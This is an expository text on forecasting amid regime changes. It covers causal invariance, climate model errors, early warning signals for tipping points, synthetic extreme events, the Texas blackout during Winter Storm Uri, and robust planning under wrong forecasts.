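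Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of skin cancer. One of its symptoms looks different on different skin tones, so a model that relies on it may fail in a new group of patients. A model that uses only causes avoids this failure, but it wastes useful information if another symptom looks the same on everyone.

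Many researchers have expected models built on causes to forecast better in new conditions, because causal inputs tend to remain stable across domains (*Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, 2024). *Causal Regularization* (2019) describes a growing belief that such generalisation requires causal models. But according to Kostin and colleagues, methods based on this stability, or invariance, frequently do worse on realistic tests than a model fitted to all the inputs. The available data often don't reveal which inputs are invariant, and even when they do, those inputs alone may predict poorly.

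A numerical example shows how a model can be less causal and still more accurate in a new environment. Let $X$ be a cause of $Y$, and $Z$ a symptom:

$$Y = X + \text{noise}, \qquad Z = Y + \text{noise},$$

where each noise term has variance 1. A forecast from the cause alone is simply $X$, with a mean squared error of 1. The best forecast from both is the average of $X$ and $Z$, with an error of 0.5. In a new environment, suppose the symptom is always higher by $c$. The forecast from the cause still has an error of 1, while the other forecast has an error of $0.5 + 0.25c^2$.

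| Shift in the symptom | Forecast from the cause | Forecast from both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.50 |

Forecasting from the cause alone is better only if the symptom shifts by more than about 1.4. Anchor regression aims for a compromise between the two. If the change affects how $Y$ depends on $X$, as in the French lockdown, the forecast from the cause also fails.

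A forecaster usually doesn't know the size of the shift, but a few observations from the new environment can help. Kostin and colleagues work out how many it takes in the case of linear models, assuming plenty of data from the old environment. With $M$ candidate sets of inputs and $n$ new observations, causal knowledge reliably helps if the best candidate's expected squared error is lower than the others' by more than roughly

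$$\frac{\log M}{n}.$$

If the gap is much smaller than this, no method can reliably find the best candidate. With four times as many new observations, a method can exploit a gap a quarter as large. In the table, the gap is only 0.06 after a shift of 1.5, so it would take many observations to see that predicting from the cause alone is better, and the gain would be small. After a shift of 4, the gap is 3.5, and a few observations would be enough. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after large shifts, which may be why it often fails to help in tests with moderate shifts.

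### What physics-based models get wrong

Physics-based climate models combine physical laws with approximate formulas fitted to past observations. Clouds, and the rising air that forms them, are too small for the models to compute directly, so modellers use these formulas instead and adjust them until the models' long-run averages match observations. The adjusted formulas could be wrong in a warmer climate.

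Physics-based models overestimate recent warming high above the tropics by almost a factor of two, an error Baxter and colleagues link to how the models treat clouds and convection. Several AI models, which learned the combined effect of these processes from data, come closer to the warming in the ERA5 reanalysis. Both kinds of model greatly underestimate how much summer winds over Europe have changed.

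Landsberg and colleagues also found that physics-based models had larger errors in their average climate than AI models did. Compared with ERA5, the AI models simulated too narrow a range of climates, while the physics-based models' range was too wide by a larger margin. However, the AI models had trained on ERA5, which has errors too. For example, it shows the air over the tropical oceans becoming drier until the early 1990s, a trend that other reconstructions don't consistently show.

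Physics-based models also face the problem that caused ACE's errors. Clouds respond both to temperature and directly to carbon dioxide, and the two have risen together, so their effects are hard to separate in observations of clouds. Physics-based models have an advantage because they use known physics to calculate how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, instead of inferring it from the trend. But the formulas for how clouds then respond remain uncertain, and current physics-based models still give different estimates of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet.

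## Can a regime change be foreseen, and what can be done when it cannot?

Forecasters can foresee some regime changes, mainly those whose cause builds up slowly or is already visible somewhere. But statistical warning signs have a poor record on real data, and many changes, including the lockdowns of 2020, give none. People can still prepare for a change they can't predict by working out which extremes are possible and making plans that still work when the forecast is wrong.

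### Slower recovery before a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system into a different state. The standard example is a shallow lake that stays clear for years while nutrients wash in, then turns murky. Removing the extra nutrients may not clear it again.

As a system nears such a point, the forces that return it to its normal state weaken, and it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down. In the running example, the persistence $\phi$ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. With noise variance 1, the variance of the series is $1/(1-\phi^2)$, so it rises with $\phi$.

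| Persistence | Share of a disturbance left after three periods | Variance of the series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 34% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 5.3 |

A rise in both autocorrelation and variance can therefore warn of a tipping point, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the system. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation both rose before the lake's food web shifted.

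Predicting the date is harder. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) explains how to estimate it by extrapolating the recovery rate, $\alpha = -\ln \phi$, to zero, the value it reaches at the tipping point. If conditions change steadily, $\alpha^2$ falls in a straight line before the most commonly studied kind of tipping point, and $\alpha$ falls in a straight line before another kind, where the system starts to oscillate. Suppose $\alpha$ has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 in ten years. Extrapolating $\alpha^2$ puts the tipping point 23 years away, and extrapolating $\alpha$ puts it 50 years away. Both estimates are wrong if conditions start to change faster or stop changing.

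### False alarms and misses

Variance can also rise because the disturbances get larger. If the noise variance in the running example goes from 1 to 4 while the persistence stays at 0.5, the variance of the series rises to 5.3, the same as when the persistence rises to 0.9. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) presents a method that compares different models of how the variance changes, instead of testing only whether it has risen. It reports few missed tipping points, and no false alarms when a system changes gradually without approaching one.

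Early warning methods can miss a regime change because the signal comes too late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the signal may appear only very close to the tipping point.

Warning signals found in past data can also mislead. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, point out that if researchers select records because a shift occurred, a warning can seem to precede even shifts due purely to chance. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) adds that researchers can choose variables, filters and thresholds that detect past tipping points accurately but fail on future ones. A trading rule chosen from a thousand for its past returns can fail in the same way.

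A fair test therefore needs systems that didn't tip as well as systems that did. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten beehives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a signal ranks a random collapsing hive above a random surviving one. Guessing gives 0.5.

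| Signal in hive temperature | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With only five hives in each group, these figures have a standard error of about 0.19, so none is clearly different from guessing. For the falling average, Proverbio and colleagues also picked the alarm threshold that best separated the two groups. On the daily data, that alarm went off for three of the five collapsing hives and for all five survivors.

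Hive temperature is an imprecise guide to a colony's strength, which partly explains the result. But even in simulations of a colony that was certain to tip, one year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant signal. Such a signal took about 1,600 days to appear, whereas mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

### Neural networks trained on simulated tipping points

A neural network might pick up patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Because records of real tipping points are scarce, researchers train such networks on simulated tipping points. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a network called EWSNet and reported that it reliably predicted real transitions, including climate changes and collapses of animal populations.

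Three of EWSNet's developers later took part in a broader test. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from nine lakes, including many that showed no transition. The results depended heavily on whether the network's training data had been rescaled.

| Version of EWSNet | Transitions it flagged | Non-transitions it cleared |
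|---|---|---|
| Unscaled training data | 88–92% | 6–20% |
| Scaled training data | 8–12% | 77–97% |

The first version raises an alarm almost every time, and the second almost never does. About 15% of the series in the study were heading for a transition. At that rate, only about 17% of the first version's alarms on monthly data would be correct, so an alarm would give a lake manager very little information. The network's developers recommend tuning it to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues didn't do, and they call their classification of the lakes a best guess.

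A newer network, TipPFN, can also use past records from the system in question. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, tested it on 15 systems, most of them simulated. The second column leaves out three systems whose types of tipping point were in the training data.

| Method | Average AUC, all 15 systems | Average AUC, other 12 systems |
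|---|---|---|
| TipPFN with two past records | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| TipPFN with none | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| An older neural classifier | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Rising variance | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Most of TipPFN's advantage comes from past records, which don't exist for an unprecedented change. In the simulations, some of its input variables also carried information about the outside pressure on the system, which was not available to methods that use a single series. TipPFN did no better than chance on recordings of brain activity before epileptic seizures. Most of the researchers work for a company that develops methods of this kind.

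### Why an outside shock gives no warning

All these signals depend on a system becoming less stable before it changes, but an outside event can move a stable system. In the running example, the persistence stays at 0.5 and the variance at 1.33 until the mean jumps, so there is nothing to detect. Similarly, French electricity demand in February 2020 contained no sign that the government would soon close the shops.

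Du Plessis and colleagues describe two other cases in which the signals can fail. A large random disturbance can push a stable system into another state. Conditions can also change too fast for a system that would have coped with the same change made slowly. A warning then requires knowing how conditions will change next, which past values of the series don't show.

### What it takes to forecast a break

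For shocks from outside, the forecaster needs information about the cause. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six requirements:

1. The break is predictable, meaning that it has causes that come before it.
2. Information about those causes exists.
3. The forecaster has that information in time.
4. The forecasting model includes it.
5. There is a workable way to choose the right model.
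6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and so are their stated uncertainties.

Their main illustration is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Nobody had the information to predict the earthquake that caused it. After the earthquake, sensors could have been used to warn nearby countries of the wave, but such sensors existed only in the Pacific. The third requirement was not met because the equipment was missing, and the Indian Ocean now has a warning system.

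Economic breaks are harder to foresee. Some causes of the financial crisis were visible beforehand, such as risky mortgage lending and high debt. Others came to light only later, including large loans that banks had kept off their balance sheets. Others depended on decisions that could have gone differently, such as letting the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. Castle and colleagues admit that they have no clear-cut example of an economic break that someone forecast in advance.

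They recommend looking beyond the usual economic variables to laws, politics and technology. In Britain, for example, a 1984 law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, and the demand for money shifted. A model built only on prices and incomes could not have predicted the shift, but someone following the legislation might have.

A successful forecast of a break can also look like a failure if people act on it and prevent the break. Castle and colleagues compare this to having a car's brakes repaired, after which nobody complains to the garage that the brakes prevented an accident.

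If a forecaster can't predict a break, Castle and colleagues suggest trying to forecast its course once it has begun. If that fails too, the last resort is a robust forecasting device.

### Generating extremes that haven't happened

To design a flood defence or a power grid, planners need to know which extreme events could occur and roughly how often, but they don't always need to know when. Historical records are usually too short to show this range and frequency, so researchers use models to generate extreme events.

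The direct way is to run a climate model until an extreme appears. For a heat wave so severe that it comes once in 10,000 years, that takes at least 100,000 simulated years. Rare-event sampling concentrates the computing on simulations that look likely to produce an extreme. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of a summer side by side in a physics-based climate model. At set times, a fast AI model forecast how hot each one would become. The algorithm then copied the promising simulations and stopped some of the others. It also weighted each simulation so that the copying didn't exaggerate how often heat waves occur. If one simulation was split into two, for instance, each counted half as much as the original.

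To check the probabilities, Lancelin and colleagues ran the same climate model 50,000 times without the algorithm. The 400 guided simulations gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary ones were accurate only up to a rarity of about once in 50 years. For the rarest events the method needed up to about 100 times less computation, although for France the gain in precision was only 10 to 25 times. The AI model on its own gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves that come every ten years or so. This check tests the sampling but not the climate model, whose heat waves may differ from real ones.

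A second approach starts from a real storm and looks for a small change that would have made it much worse. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a differentiable weather model, which lets a computer calculate how changing any starting value would alter the forecast. In 2022, Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic to Canada. The researchers adjusted the weather two days earlier in 1,000 small steps, each designed to bring a stronger storm to the part of the US coast that Hurricane Sandy hit in 2012, and penalised large changes. In the resulting simulation, Fiona turned west like Sandy, and its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with Sandy's 940 (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

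Hakim and Agrawal checked in several ways whether this storm was plausible:

- Two finer versions of the weather model, started from the same altered conditions, produced nearly the same storm, with pressures of 927 and 929.
- The altered weather included a mass of cold air about as cold as the record for the time of year at two nearby weather stations.
- None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of a similar size came close to producing the storm, so it is probably very unlikely.

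The method worked on four other hurricanes too, but it gives no probabilities. The model is also too coarse to show a hurricane's core.

Other generated events fail such checks. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to generate 1,000 possible 66-hour histories that all end in the same extreme event. For the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, every history started 0.4 to 5.8 °C too warm and then stayed warm, whereas the real heat wave built up rapidly. A planner who relied on these histories would be misled about the days before such an event.

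Generated events can still help when the record is short. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* reports a test on two river catchments in Houston. The 12 historical storms alone covered 60% of the flood patterns that the researchers had held back, and adding storms generated by StormGen raised this to 76%. The paper cautions that planners should count the generated storms as scenarios and not as extra years of data, because the generator doesn't produce storms at the rate they occur in nature.

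Generated extremes could also fill gaps in the training data of AI weather models, such as a lack of very strong cyclones. Both Lancelin et al. and Hakim and Agrawal suggest this, but neither team has tried it.

### Winter Storm Uri

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri left millions of Texans without power for days. Zhao and colleagues list the blackout among the failures of forecasting models, but two kinds of forecast were involved. One was the short-range forecast of demand over the next few days, which the operator uses to schedule power plants. The other was the planning assumption, made months or years ahead, which determines how many plants there are and how much cold they can withstand.

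The grid operator, ERCOT, planned for far too mild a winter. It published its expectations beforehand and later estimated what demand would have been without the power cuts.

| | Peak demand (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Expected winter peak | 57,699 |
| Extreme case, based on the cold winter of 2011 | 67,208 |
| Estimated peak without power cuts | 76,819 |

The estimated peak demand was 33% above the expected peak and 14% above the extreme case. The peak had to be calculated because nobody could measure what homes without power would have used.

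The short-range forecasts gave some warning. ERCOT announced on 11 February that it expected record winter demand, and on 14 February it asked customers to save electricity. The power cuts began early the next morning. A few days' notice is enough to make such an appeal but not to protect power plants and gas supplies against the cold.

Even a perfect demand forecast would not have prevented the blackout, because supply failed too. According to the inquiry by federal regulators and NERC, which oversees grid reliability, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable for more than two days. Planners needed a scenario that combined record demand with frozen power plants.

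### Plans that survive a wrong forecast

Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues in *The Black Swan* (2007) that people should worry less about predicting rare events and more about what such events would do to them. The probabilities of rare events are the hardest to estimate, and those events often do the most damage. For example, a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 has a 61% chance of not appearing in a 50-year record. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, it has a 95% chance of not appearing. A record without the disaster is therefore only weak evidence that the lower probability is the right one, though the expected damage differs tenfold between the two.

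Forecasters reply that protection costs money, and that probabilities show when it is worth paying for. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that nobody needs a warning before taking an action that costs nothing. For other actions, the value of a warning depends on the costs of false alarms and misses, and on how early the warning comes.

Suppose protection costs 1 a day, and a disaster on an unprotected day costs 20. Disasters happen on one day in 100. A warning system flags five days in 100 and catches 80% of the disasters. Then the regime changes, so that disasters become ten times as common and the warnings are no better than chance.

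| Policy | Cost per 100 days, old regime | Cost per 100 days, new regime |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 20 | 200 |
| Protect when warned | 9 | 195 |
| Always protect | 100 | 100 |

The warnings are worth having in the old regime, but permanent protection is better in the new one. On average, permanent protection is cheaper only if the new regime prevails about half the time. This supports the forecasters, but it assumes that losses can be averaged. Taleb's argument is much stronger when a single loss would be ruinous, because a bankrupt firm can't earn the money back later.

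Most organisations can combine the two approaches. Suppose a supplier must schedule supply one period ahead, and demand follows the running example, in which it jumps once in 104 periods and the old model is corrected ten periods later. A reserve of 1.64 above the old model's forecast meets demand 95% of the time before the jump, but only 36% of the time after it. The supplier could hold a larger reserve or switch to a fallback model, which here is the "same as last period" rule.

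| Policy | Total shortage over 104 periods | Extra supply scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, reserve of 1.64 | 8.0 | |
| Old model, reserve of 3.64 | 0.2 | 208 |
| Same as last period, reserve of 1.89 | 3.2 | 42 |

The larger reserve removes nearly all the shortage, but it is worthwhile only if a unit of shortage costs more than about 27 times as much as a unit of supply. The fallback rule is worthwhile only if the ratio is above about nine. But only a reserve helps with the shortage in the first period after the jump. Running both models and switching only after the old one had failed would lower the extra cost in calm times but delay the switch.

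People can improve a forecast by overriding the model when they know something that isn't in the data, such as the date a lockdown begins. But people also intervene without such knowledge, and this can make forecasts slightly worse, as it did for the winners of the 2021 electricity forecasting competition.
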